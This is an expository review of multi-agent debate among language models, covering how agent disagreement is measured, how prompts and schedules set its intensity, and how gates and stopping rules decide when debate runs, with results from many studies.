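# Limits on disagreement in multi-agent and debate-based AI reasoning

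## How AI agents debate and how their disagreement is measured

Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting better answers from large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A designer puts the same question to several agents, lets them read each other's answers and reasons, and asks them to answer again. An agent here is one instance of a language model, or one separately prompted pass of the same model, that gives its own answer. Designers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, roughly as colleagues do when reviewing a draft together.

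Many designs limit how agents argue. An intensity limit is an instruction or setting that fixes how strongly or how often an agent opposes the others. A duration limit, or stopping rule, ends the debate when a condition is met, such as full agreement or a set number of turns. A cumulative disagreement budget caps the total disagreement over the whole debate and triggers a fixed action when the total reaches the cap. Some limits mainly save money, since every extra turn uses computation, and the agents may well still disagree when they reach one. Others directly influence the dissent. A limit's effect also depends on what its designer counts as disagreement, and researchers measure it in several ways that can give different results.

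### The standard procedure

Much of the later work starts from a procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first version May 2023). Several copies of a model, called agents, each solve the problem on their own. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It repeats this for several rounds, where a round is one cycle in which every agent speaks or revises once. If the agents still differ at the end, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

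One illustration is a word problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent immediately answers correctly. The other sets up the wrong equations, tries some values and answers 225. After reading its partner's solution, it corrects the number of rubies to 140 but still misreads the part about the emeralds and answers 560. In the third round it answers 595, but its message contains no new calculation, only a statement that it agrees with the other agent. The transcript alone doesn't show whether it found its mistake about the emeralds or whether this was conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it, without a reason that supports it.

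*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) formalizes the same procedure. At round 0, each agent sees only the question. At every later round, it sees the question and all the responses from the previous round, including its own. A separate function extracts the short answer from each response ("blue" from "during the day, the sky is blue") so that a program can check whether the agents' answers match. The debate ends when they match, or at round T if they still don't, so even the simplest version of debate has a built-in time limit. Du and colleagues number the independent answers as round 1 instead of round 0, so "two rounds" can mean one exchange in one paper and two in another.

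Tillmann's review of the field, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), found three main ways that debates end: a majority vote, a ruling by a judge (usually another model that reads the transcript), or consensus, where no agent objects to the proposed answer. In almost all the papers reviewed, debates also stop after a fixed number of rounds, since agents that never agree would otherwise go on forever.

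### Voting and self-criticism

Majority voting without debate is an alternative that takes less compute. Several agents, or several samples from one model, answer without seeing each other's work, and the most common answer wins. The case for voting goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if each voter in a large group is right more often than not, the majority will very reliably be right. His argument assumes that the voters are independent, but Shu (2026) points out in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* that language models' errors are strongly correlated.

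A single model can also criticise its own draft. *iMAD* (2025), for example, prompts one agent to answer a multiple-choice question step by step, argue against its own answer, and then confirm a choice. The agent must report its confidence in both the original answer and the forced objection.

Du and colleagues compared all of these on ChatGPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds for the debates. Accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

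| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| One agent that criticises its draft | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote, no exchange | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Debate did better on both, but the results come from a model that is now several generations old. The ranges for voting and debate overlap on the school maths, and three agents that debate use more computation than three that each answer once. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites several later comparisons in which debate did not consistently beat a single well-prompted model or a vote over repeated samples.

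Another problem with such comparisons is that a model may change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports an experiment that separates this effect from the influence of other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Each agent then reconsidered nearly all of the disputed questions under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their full reasoning. Alone, agents kept their answer in 3,277 of 5,200 cases, so they changed it more than a third of the time without any debate. Without this condition, some of those changes would have been attributed to the other agents.

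### Which designs are usual

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, July 2026) surveys 141 studies that describe 151 distinct designs. It counts a design as debate only if two or more agents discuss the same task and can make opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work and an agent sending feedback to another that never replies.

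The typical debate design still looks a lot like the one from 2023. All the agents run on the same underlying model in 81.5% of designs. Every agent receives every other agent's messages in 72.2%, and messages are passed on word for word in 86.1%. Agents speak simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. In 53.6%, agents are assigned different personas, such as an "angel" and a "devil" debater, so a good deal of the disagreement in this literature comes from the prompt.

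The agents make the final decision collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge makes it in 39.1%. Among the 97 designs that formally specify how they settle on an answer, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% continue until the agents are unanimous, usually with a maximum number of rounds. Motger and colleagues think the field's usual pattern arose by convention, with very little systematic comparison of the alternatives. The percentages cover work found in searches that ended in July 2025.

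### Three measures of disagreement

Researchers most often measure disagreement by comparing the agents' answers. Answer disagreement is the share of agent pairs whose current answers differ. Three agents form three pairs, so if two say A and one says B, two of the three pairs differ and the score is 0.67. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports 686 such splits in 1,754 three-agent debates (39.1%).

The score is easy to compute, but it depends on the size of the panel. When seven agents split four to three, the most even split possible between two answers, 12 of their 21 pairs differ. This gives a score of 0.57, which is lower than the score for the three agents above. A designer who reuses a small panel's threshold for a larger panel therefore changes the limit unintentionally.

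Researchers also use several related measures. Shu uses the vote margin, the difference in votes between the two sides, which is 1 for a four-to-three split and 7 for a unanimous panel of seven. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) uses the entropy of the votes, a measure of how spread out they are. For three agents, it is zero when all match, 0.92 bits for a two-to-one split and 1.58 bits when all three differ. To follow disagreement over time, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures the fraction of initially divided questions that end in unanimity and the fraction of those unanimous answers that are correct. The second measure is necessary because agreement can rise very fast with little change in accuracy. On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous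 verdicts from a panel of seven models rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Disagreement between answers also depends on how many answers are available. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, had models diagnose 1,500 cases from lists of symptoms. Accuracy reached 95–97% when the models chose from 30 permitted diagnoses. When they could name any disease, agreement fell sharply and accuracy dropped to 73–78%. Exact matches are even less informative for numerical answers, so *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) instead measures how much the variance between the agents' forecasts shrinks from the first round to the last.

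An answer is only an agent's top choice, however, and it leaves out how sure the agent is. Belief divergence is the distance between the probabilities that agents assign to the possible answers. Chang and Chang compute it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two agents with probability distributions P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / M(y)], with the sum running over all possible answers y.

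M is the average of the two distributions, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each agent's distribution is from that average. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0, when the agents assign identical probabilities, to 1 bit, when no answer gets a nonzero probability from both.

On a question with two possible answers, A and B, one agent might give A a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. They choose different answers, so answer disagreement is at its maximum of 1. But both are very close to their average distribution of 0.5 for each answer, so their divergence is only 0.03 bits. If two agents instead give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51, both choose A and answer disagreement is zero. Their average probability for A is 0.75. The first agent is 0.35 bits from the average distribution and the second is 0.19 bits from it, which gives a divergence of 0.27 bits,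 about nine times that of the first pair. The divergence is larger because one agent is nearly certain and the other is almost undecided, whereas both agents in the first pair are unsure.

The effect of a limit therefore depends on which measure of disagreement it uses. A rule that stops the debate once all answers match would stop the second pair and let the first pair continue. A rule that stops it once divergence drops below 0.1 bits would do the reverse. The gap grows if a designer adds up disagreement across rounds. If the agents' positions stay the same for five rounds, the first pair's total is 5 for answer disagreement but only 0.15 bits for divergence, while the second pair's totals are 0 and about 1.4 bits.

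To measure belief divergence, researchers first have to obtain these probabilities. They can ask the agents, as in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where the prompts have each agent end with a confidence score from 0 to 100. They can also read the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, as Qian did for two models with published weights. Once those models had stated an answer, its probability stayed close to 1 and hardly moved even after another agent challenged it. Belief divergence is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and when they are all near 0 or 1, it adds little information beyond the answers themselves.

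A third approach compares what agents write. Language-inference models classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) converts these labels into a distance between two texts, which is 0 if each follows from the other, 1 if they contradict and 0.5 otherwise. It then sums the distances over successive steps, giving later steps less weight. The system compares two independent runs of one agent, not a debate, but the same method could keep a running total of disagreement between debating agents.

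Agents can contradict each other in their reasoning even when they give the same answer. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents who all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat with symptoms, so answer disagreement is zero, but who explain the drug's effect by three mutually exclusive mechanisms. To find such cases, they split each agent's reasoning into steps, match the steps between agents who chose the same answer, and count how many matched pairs the classifier flags as contradictions. On 500 medical exam questions, this rate dropped from 0.104 to 0.035 after one round of debate.

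That may not mean the agents resolved their differences. The measure needs at least two agents with the same answer, so 15.2% of the questions dropped out after the debate, and these were disproportionately the harder ones. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing questions, the rate is 0.182, above the 0.108 for agents who never talked to each other. Wang and Yang's combined alignment score, which uses both contradictions and similarity of wording, also correlated only weakly with human experts' ratings (0.26). Text-based measures detect something that the other two miss, but a hard limit based on one would depend on a fairly noisy measure.

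All three measures also fail to show whether an agent holds the position it writes. Expressed disagreement is what an agent says against others, and held disagreement is a difference in the answers the agents would choose themselves. Qian measured them separately by recording how much each agent reported agreeing, how an outside judge read its text, and whether its chosen option changed. Telling agents to be friendly or hostile greatly changed the agreement they reported, but in at least 92% of comparisons the chosen option was the same at the end of the debate as at the start.

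### Why agents disagree

When agents split two to one, their agreement score is 0.67 whether they disagree about a sum or about immigration policy. Whether more debate can help depends on the cause of the split, and there are at least four possible causes.

The simplest source of disagreement is a factual error, such as the miscounted emeralds. Another agent can point to the line where the error occurred, so the agents can in principle settle the disagreement by arguing.

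Agents can also disagree because they use different methods, even if neither has made a mistake. Shu's experiments check computer programs in two ways. A language model reads the code and may accept code that only looks right, while a partial test run executes the code and misses any bug that the chosen inputs don't trigger. If the two verdicts conflict, repeating them more forcefully won't show which method to trust in that case. When different methods agree, the result deserves more confidence than if the same calculation were done twice, as in Du and colleagues' example of finding a triangle's area with two formulas.

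Agents may also lack information they need. In the prompts from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, only some agents can read the supporting document, and the others have to rely on their role and the debate so far. Debate can help a lot here, provided the informed agents share what they know. In Chang and Chang's medical cases, no agent had the missing information. The records listed current symptoms but no laboratory results or patient history, and debate could not supply these. Chang and Chang's system responds to remaining uncertainty by listing what to look up next, which seems more sensible than another round of debate.

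The last source of disagreement is a conflict of values. Qian's 50 questions come from a collection of survey items on political and social issues, and they have no correct option. Two agents could agree on all the facts about such an issue and still rank the outcomes differently. If one gives way, the panel becomes unanimous without correcting any error, and readers of the final answer no longer learn that there was a choice to make.

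## Telling agents how strongly to disagree

The simplest way to limit disagreement is to write the limit into the prompt. Designers can tell an agent in one sentence to challenge everything it reads or to look for common ground, which adds almost no computation to the debate. Some designers keep the level of opposition fixed, while others start high and lower it as the debate goes on. Both groups assume that the instruction affects how agents reason as well as how they word their replies.

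### Asking for opposition in words

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) built opposition into the debaters' roles because self-criticism rarely led a model to a different answer. Once a model was confident, further reflection produced no new ideas, even when the answer was wrong. The first debater answers the question. The second debater's prompt states that this debater disagrees with the first and asks for its own answer and reasons. A third model acts as judge.

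One test item is a Chinese sentence that literally reads "eat up an enemy division", where "eat up" is a military expression for destroying a unit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated it literally when they worked alone, and so did the first debater. The second debater objected and proposed "eliminate an enemy division". The judge had no preference after the first round but chose "eliminate" after the second.

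Liang and colleagues picked tasks where the obvious answer is usually wrong. On 200 such arithmetic puzzles, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while self-criticism reached 27.5% and a vote over repeated samples reached 29.5%. On 200 sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated the debate's translations 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for the model alone and 3.43 with self-criticism. These results are outdated, since the model dates from March 2023.

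The researchers varied how much disagreement they asked for by changing one sentence in the instructions that both debaters receive. The mildest version required full consensus on every point. The default only told the debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. A stronger version asked for disagreement on most points, and the strongest required it on every point.

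Liang and colleagues compared the four versions on the sentences with ambiguous words. Debaters that had to oppose each other produced better translations than debaters that had to agree. But the strongest instruction, which pushed measured disagreement to 0.988 out of 1, did not give the best results. They speculate that constant opposition polarises the debate, so that winning the argument matters more than finding the truth, but the experiment did not test this.

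A simpler explanation is that a debater that must disagree on every point also has to attack correct translations, and the judge may then pick the wrong side. The judge did lean towards the objector, who was the second debater. When all three roles used GPT-3.5, the judge chose the second debater 104 times and the first 87 times, with nine ties. When all three used GPT-4, it chose the second 124 times and the first 67 times. This leaning helps on trick questions, where the first answer is often wrong, but it could easily do harm on ordinary questions.

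More opposition also increased variety more than it improved accuracy. Self-criticism scored 19.3 and debate 49.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much the second translation differs from the first, but the rate of ambiguity errors fell only from 29.0% to 24.8%.

The judge also limits how long the opposition lasts. After each round, it ends the debate if it decides it has seen a correct solution. If it hasn't seen one after three rounds, it has to extract an answer from the transcript. Most debates ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues forced every debate to run to a fixed round, the automatic quality score was highest at round one, but still lower than when the judge could choose when to stop. Their results on intensity therefore come from debates that the judge could end early, and the strongest instruction might do worse if it couldn't.

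### Asking for agreement as a percentage

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared several debate designs with methods that don't use debate, mostly using GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues' design did poorly on medical questions. Averaged over all the datasets, its final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater, which contradicts the first even when the first is right.

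They therefore added a sentence to the second debater's prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied X from 0 to 100. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, adjusting X improved the design's accuracy by about 15% and that of Du and colleagues' standard procedure by about 5%. It hardly affected ChatEval, a third design, in which agents answer in turn or simultaneously with access to the earlier answers.

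The design worked best with X at 90, which took it from the worst method to the best on a larger set of 1,273 medical questions. It beat Medprompt, which samples several step-by-step answers and combines them without debate. Smit and colleagues see this as evidence that debate is sensitive to its settings and can do very well once tuned. That seems right, but in the winning version the second debater is supposed to agree nine times out of ten. Much of the improvement probably came from stopping that debater from attacking good answers, which a designer could also do by removing it.

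The percentage also works more like a hint about attitude than a rate an agent can follow, because each agent handles one question at a time and keeps no count of how often it has agreed. It therefore matters that Smit and colleagues also measured how often the agents actually agreed. They found that agreement in the first round changed with the prompt in Liang and colleagues' design, and they suspect that ChatEval's agents are harder to influence this way.

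On the counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles, by contrast, more disagreement improved accuracy. Smit and colleagues think this is because the puzzles are designed to make the first answer wrong. The puzzles' format may also have contributed. Smit and colleagues used 50 of them and added two suggested answers to each, so an agent that had to disagree had only one option left. Full opposition therefore guaranteed that the judge saw the correct answer, which wouldn't be guaranteed with four options. With 50 puzzles, each puzzle accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

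In another comparison, without the percentage prompt, Smit and colleagues got a similar result. They chose each method's settings on some datasets and tested them on another of the same type. Liang and colleagues' design was the only one that did worse than a single agent on the medical datasets, but it was one of only two that did better on the non-medical datasets.

The best setting for GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-4 but transferred poorly to the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. Smit and colleagues suspect that a difference in architecture is the cause. All three models are now old, so the value of 90 is better treated as an example of tuning than as a recommendation.

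### Why no single level works everywhere

A small calculation shows why compulsory opposition can help on one kind of question and hurt on another. Suppose the first debater is right with probability p and the second always disagrees. When the first is wrong, the second finds the right answer with probability q. When one of the two is right, the judge picks that one with probability j. The debate's accuracy is then

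p × j + (1 − p) × q × j

The first term covers correct answers that survive the attack, and the second covers wrong answers that the objection fixes.

With illustrative values of q = 0.5 and j = 0.7, if the first debater is right 60% of the time, the debate is right 0.42 + 0.14 = 56% of the time, so opposition lowers accuracy by four percentage points. If the first debater is right 26% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on Liang and colleagues' puzzles, the debate is right 0.18 + 0.26 = 44% of the time, a gain of 18 points. With these values, opposition improves accuracy whenever the first debater is right less than about 54% of the time.

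This explains both patterns without invoking polarisation. It also means that anyone setting the level of disagreement in advance would need to know how often first answers are wrong, how good the objections are, and how reliable the judge is. A better judge makes opposition safer because fewer correct answers get lost. A second debater that objects only when it finds a real error would do better than one with any fixed level of disagreement, but putting a percentage in the prompt can't give it that ability.

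### Lowering the level as the debate goes on

A fixed level of disagreement has to suit both the first round, when agents may need to explore alternatives, and the last, when they need to settle on an answer. Chang and Chang's system, MACI, lowers the level over the course of the debate. It develops an idea from Chang's earlier SocraSynth (2023), which adjusted only how contentious the agents were. MACI also sets how good the evidence must be before an argument can enter the debate.

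The contentiousness level is a number that a moderator program puts into the agents' instructions. At 0.9 the agents should challenge each other aggressively, and at 0.5 they should build on points of agreement. If the evidence found at the start is good and the agents already mostly agree, the debate begins at 0.7. If the evidence is poor and they disagree a lot, it begins at 0.9, and all other cases begin at 0.8. The moderator then follows four signals:

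| Signal | How MACI computes it |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' stated probabilities |
| Evidence overlap | Passages that both agents cite, as a share of all the passages cited |
| Evidence quality | Similarity between the cited passages and a reference for the task, based on numerical representations of the text |
| Argument quality | Average score that other language models give for evidence, logic and relevance |

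The moderator also calculates information gain, which is how much more certain the agents' combined prediction became in the latest round. The combined prediction gives more weight to agents with better argument scores. The level for the next round is then

new level = old level − 0.2 × (1 if information gain has stalled) − 0.2 × (1 if disagreement has stopped falling)

and it never goes below zero. From 0.9, one stall lowers the level to 0.7 and two lower it to 0.5. When information gain stalls, the moderator also raises the minimum scores for evidence and arguments, so later rounds admit only stronger material.

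The moderator ends the debate when both kinds of progress have stalled for two rounds in a row, provided the evidence is good enough and the agents cite enough of the same passages (an overlap of at least 0.30). The overlap condition is meant to catch agents that give the same diagnosis for unrelated reasons. The moderator also ends the debate if the token budget runs out or the arguments stay weak for a long time.

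#### What the guarantees assume

Chang and Chang prove that, under certain assumptions, disagreement never increases and the debate always ends. The main assumption is that agents update by averaging. In the simplest version, each agent moves the same fraction λ of the way from its own prediction p towards the group's average prediction m:

new p = (1 − λ) p + λ m

The average itself stays where it was. Because KL divergence is convex, each agent's distance from the average shrinks at least in proportion:

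KL(new p ‖ m) ≤ (1 − λ) KL(p ‖ m)

If λ is 0.5, disagreement at least halves in every round, so a starting value of 0.56 bits falls below 0.05 within four rounds.

Their own result is more general and allows bounded noise in the updates. The expected number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the smallest improvement that counts as progress. Intuitively, the agents start with a finite amount of disagreement, so it can't keep falling by at least ε forever. If every round also removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement, as in the simple version, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). A separate result covers an optional scheduler that learns how fast to change the two controls within a token budget, but the main experiments use the fixed rule above.

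Language models don't have to average, however. An agent that reads a strong objection may ignore it, switch completely, or become more certain of its original answer, and an instruction to challenge aggressively could encourage the last of these. The proof also covers only agreement and stopping, not accuracy, so two agents that average two wrong diagnoses will satisfy its conditions and agree on a wrong diagnosis.

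#### What the schedule adds

Chang and Chang tested MACI on the 1,500 cases where models could name any disease. The agents worked in pairs drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The table also shows the results of removing one part of the system at a time. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

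| System | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1 | 0.126 | 6.8 |
| Majority vote of 20 | 73.9 | 0.139 | 92.3 |
| Vote over 20 chains of reasoning | 74.7 | 0.147 | 128.6 |
| Debate at a fixed intensity | 74.1 | 0.103 | 22.6 |
| MACI | 77.8 | 0.081 | 18.4 |
| MACI, level kept high | 73.9 | 0.112 | – |
| MACI, level kept low | 71.8 | 0.099 | – |
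| MACI, no minimum evidence quality | 72.6 | 0.121 | – |
| MACI, equal weight for both agents | 74.8 | 0.094 | – |

Full MACI was the most accurate and the best calibrated. It used fewer tokens than fixed-intensity debate but 2.7 times as many as a single model. Accuracy was 3.9 percentage points lower when the intensity stayed high throughout, and 6.0 points lower when it stayed low, which put the system slightly behind the best single model. These results are the most direct evidence so far for changing the intensity during a debate.

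But the evidence threshold mattered about as much as the schedule. Removing it lowered the score by 5.2 points, so we can't tell from the comparison with fixed-intensity debate how much of MACI's advantage comes from its control of disagreement. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-4o and Claude together reached 78.6%, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone, while GPT-4o and Gemini reached only 75.1%.

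The ablations test a level that never changes, but not one that drops by 0.2 each round whatever the signals show, which would also be a useful comparison. One worked example suggests that the level may have dropped in roughly this way. GPT-4o and Gemini diagnose a patient with fever, rash, joint pain and pain behind the eyes. At level 0.9, GPT-4o gives dengue 60%, and Gemini gives "viral infection" 60%. The divergence is 0.56 bits, although part of this comes from how specific the labels are, since dengue is a viral infection. At 0.7, Gemini switches to dengue at 50%. At 0.5, both give dengue 60%, chikungunya 35% and Zika 5%, and the debate ends.

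Dengue was the correct diagnosis, but disagreement was still falling fast, from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02, each time the instructed level dropped and when the debate stopped. Under the published rule, neither a stall in disagreement nor a two-round plateau could have triggered the drops or the stop. A simple countdown would explain the example just as well and be much easier to build.

Chang and Chang also used MACI to rate political bias in 619 news articles about scandals, with one agent starting from a Democratic framing and the other from a Republican one. The average distance from a neutral rating was 0.12 with MACI, 0.38 for debate without a schedule, and 0.51 when they averaged the ratings of Democratic and Republican annotators. Keeping the level of disagreement high gave 0.31, and keeping it low gave 0.26. The schedule brought the ratings closer to neutral, but it is hard to count this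 as an improvement in accuracy, because some of the articles may really be biased and a program that rated every article as neutral would get the best possible score, zero.

### Whether agents change their answers or only their tone

Every design above relies on the instruction changing more than the agents' wording. Chang and Chang tested this by running 25 debates at each of five levels of disagreement. In the first round, the divergence between the agents' probabilities averaged 0.46 at level 0.9 and 0.22 at level 0.1. A simple text classifier could also distinguish the levels fairly well (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Information gain per round was highest at the middle level, 0.5, which fits the idea that both extremes waste effort.

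The probabilities used in this check are stated by the agents themselves during the debate. An agent told to be confrontational might state probabilities further from its opponent's just to follow that instruction, so the result could still reflect how strongly the agents express disagreement rather than how much they actually disagree.

In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents recorded an agreement level and a separate answer alongside each reply, but other agents saw only the reply. For each reply, a program assigned a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground, and the hostile one was to stress-test each position and not agree without a substantive reason.

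Under friendly instructions, 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the mix of models, compared with 10–19% under hostile instructions. The range under neutral instructions was 65–92%, so these models mostly agree by default. When two copies of one model debated under hostile instructions, 71.3% of replies reported qualified agreement. Only 12.0% leaned towards disagreement, compared with 43.7% when the two agents came from different developers. Only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement.

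The agents' own answers moved far less. In two-agent debates, they changed their answer in only 4.1–5.2% of the replies that Qian sampled. In one exchange, two agents both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. One of them, instructed to be hostile, attacked two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The second agent accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. The instruction improved the reasoning here, but measuring only final answers would miss the improvement.

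An agent given hostile instructions can still decide whether it has something to object to. Qian therefore ran a stricter test on pairs of agents from different developers. At a chosen point in an existing debate, Qian privately instructed one agent, the challenger, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent, the recipient, then replied without knowing about the instruction. Qian compared 300 such cases with the original continuations of the same debates.

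| | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers reporting strong agreement | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Recipients reporting strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipients leaning towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipients choosing a different option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

All of the challengers reported disagreement, as instructed. The 76.0% figure is for the recipients, who were not told to take the opposite side. A designer who forces one agent to object will therefore get two agents that sound opposed. But the share of recipients that changed their answer rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about four cases in 300.

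The arguments had some effect on at least one model, which kept its answer but endorsed its reasons less strongly. Qian measured how strongly two of the models still endorsed their earlier written positions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen3.8-27B's rating was 5.54 after a forced objection, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text of the same length. In the original debates, it dropped only to 6.26. The other model, Inkling, barely changed its rating in either case.

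These results do not necessarily contradict the gains that Liang and colleagues and Smit and colleagues found, because the designs have different ways of selecting the final answer. In Liang and colleagues' debates, the second debater has to offer a different answer and the judge can select it, so the system's answer can improve even if neither debater changes its mind. When agents keep their options and a majority vote decides the answer, hostile language cannot change the result this way. An intensity setting that works with a judge may therefore have little effect in a design that relies on the agents to persuade each other.

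The type of question also matters, because a model can keep its opinion after hearing a counterargument without making a mistake, but not a wrong sum after someone points out the error. The same experiment on mathematics might show many more changed answers. Other instructions might too, since Qian tried only one wording for each tone. Even so, the prompt's tone would strongly affect a limit based on reported disagreement, and a designer could use up the whole allowance just by asking agents to be hostile.

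Agents did change their answers when they accepted an objection. After a reply that leaned towards disagreement, agents that strongly agreed with the objection switched options every time in debates between copies of one model or models from one family. In debates between models from different developers, they switched in 55% of cases. Each of these groups had 20 cases or fewer. In one case, the objecting agent pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the other agent hadn't considered. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information or tools instead of relying on differences in behaviour, but leaves a direct test to future work.

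## Limiting when debate starts, how long it runs and which objections count

Designers can also control the debate from outside, without changing the agents' instructions. A gate determines whether a question goes to debate, a stopping rule determines when the debate ends, and an admissibility rule determines which objections can block an answer. A program can enforce a gate or a stopping rule exactly, but not an instruction to agree 90% of the time.

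### Gates that read a single answer

Most debates don't change whether the answer is right. In *iMAD*'s tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used Liang and colleagues' design to debate every question in six datasets. Debate corrected a wrong answer on 4.9–19.1% of questions, depending on the dataset, and made a correct one wrong on 3.4–14.0%. It also used about four to six times as many tokens as a single agent.

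iMAD tries to find the useful debates in advance from a single agent's self-criticism. A program extracts 41 features from the question and from the agent's arguments for and against its own answer, such as readability, counts of nouns and verbs, and hedging words. A small neural network combines these with the stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.7, the question goes to debate. Otherwise the system keeps the agent's answer.

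The idea is that a model that argues both sides about equally well is hesitating, so other agents may be able to correct it. Debate is less likely to fix an error that the model defends confidently and coherently. On medical exam questions, the network triggered debate for 60% of the errors that debate would fix and only 9% of those that debate would leave wrong. It learned this distinction even though its training labels only recorded whether the single agent was right, not whether debate would have helped.

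| Dataset | One agent | Debate on every question | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 76.6% (653 tokens) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| Exam questions, many subjects | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| School maths | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) |

On these datasets, the gate used about 70% fewer tokens than debating every question. The paper's headline saving of 92% is relative to a design that uses many more tokens, in which five agents debate in subgroups.

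A gate can also be more accurate than debating every question, because it prevents some debates that would make correct answers wrong. The difference in accuracy is the share of questions where it prevents such a debate, minus the share where it skips one that would have fixed an error. On school maths, the shares were 11.3% and 2.9%, giving the gain of 8.4 percentage points. On the medical questions, they were 4.9% and 4.8%, so the gate saved tokens but left accuracy almost unchanged. The large gain on maths therefore depends on a debate design that often makes correct answers wrong.

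A simpler gate, DOWN, starts a debate when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, it used slightly fewer tokens than iMAD but scored only 79.2% on the medical questions and 72.6% on school maths. Gemini often gave wrong answers high confidence, so many of them were never debated.

### Gates that count disagreement

Another option is to sample several answers and open a debate only if they differ. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested this on 300 questions that require combining several facts. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, each answered every question three times. Separately, two agents debated every question and a moderator gave the final answer. The researchers could then compare debate with voting at each level of vote entropy, a measure of how much the sampled answers differed.

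| Three sampled answers | Vote entropy | Model | Questions | Debate fixed the vote | Debate broke the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All match | 0 bits | Llama | 127 | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| | | Ministral | 98 | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Two match | 0.92 bits | Llama | 99 | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| | | Ministral | 109 | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| All differ | 1.58 bits | Llama | 74 | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| | | Ministral | 93 | 15.1% | 9.7% |

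Debate did more good than harm only when all three answers differed. For Llama, this was mainly because debate did little harm, turning a correct vote wrong on only two of 74 questions. The researchers conclude that high entropy is a better sign that debate is safe than that it is useful.

Debate is safer on these questions largely because a vote with three different answers is usually wrong already. Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. For Ministral, debate overturned about half of the 18 correct answers in this group, but only 11% of its correct unanimous answers. High disagreement therefore means that there are fewer correct answers to lose, not that a correct answer will survive debate.

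A gate based on disagreement also misses most of the debates that would help. On 31 of the 47 questions where debate fixed Llama's vote, at least two of the three samples matched. All three matched on only 17 of those 31, although the paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous. No entropy threshold can separate these questions from the ones where debate does harm, because both kinds have the same votes.

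Debating only when all three answers differed gave Llama an accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for its best single method, and Ministral 50.7%, compared with 49.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Always choosing correctly between voting and debate would have reached 56.0% for Llama and 58.0% for Ministral.

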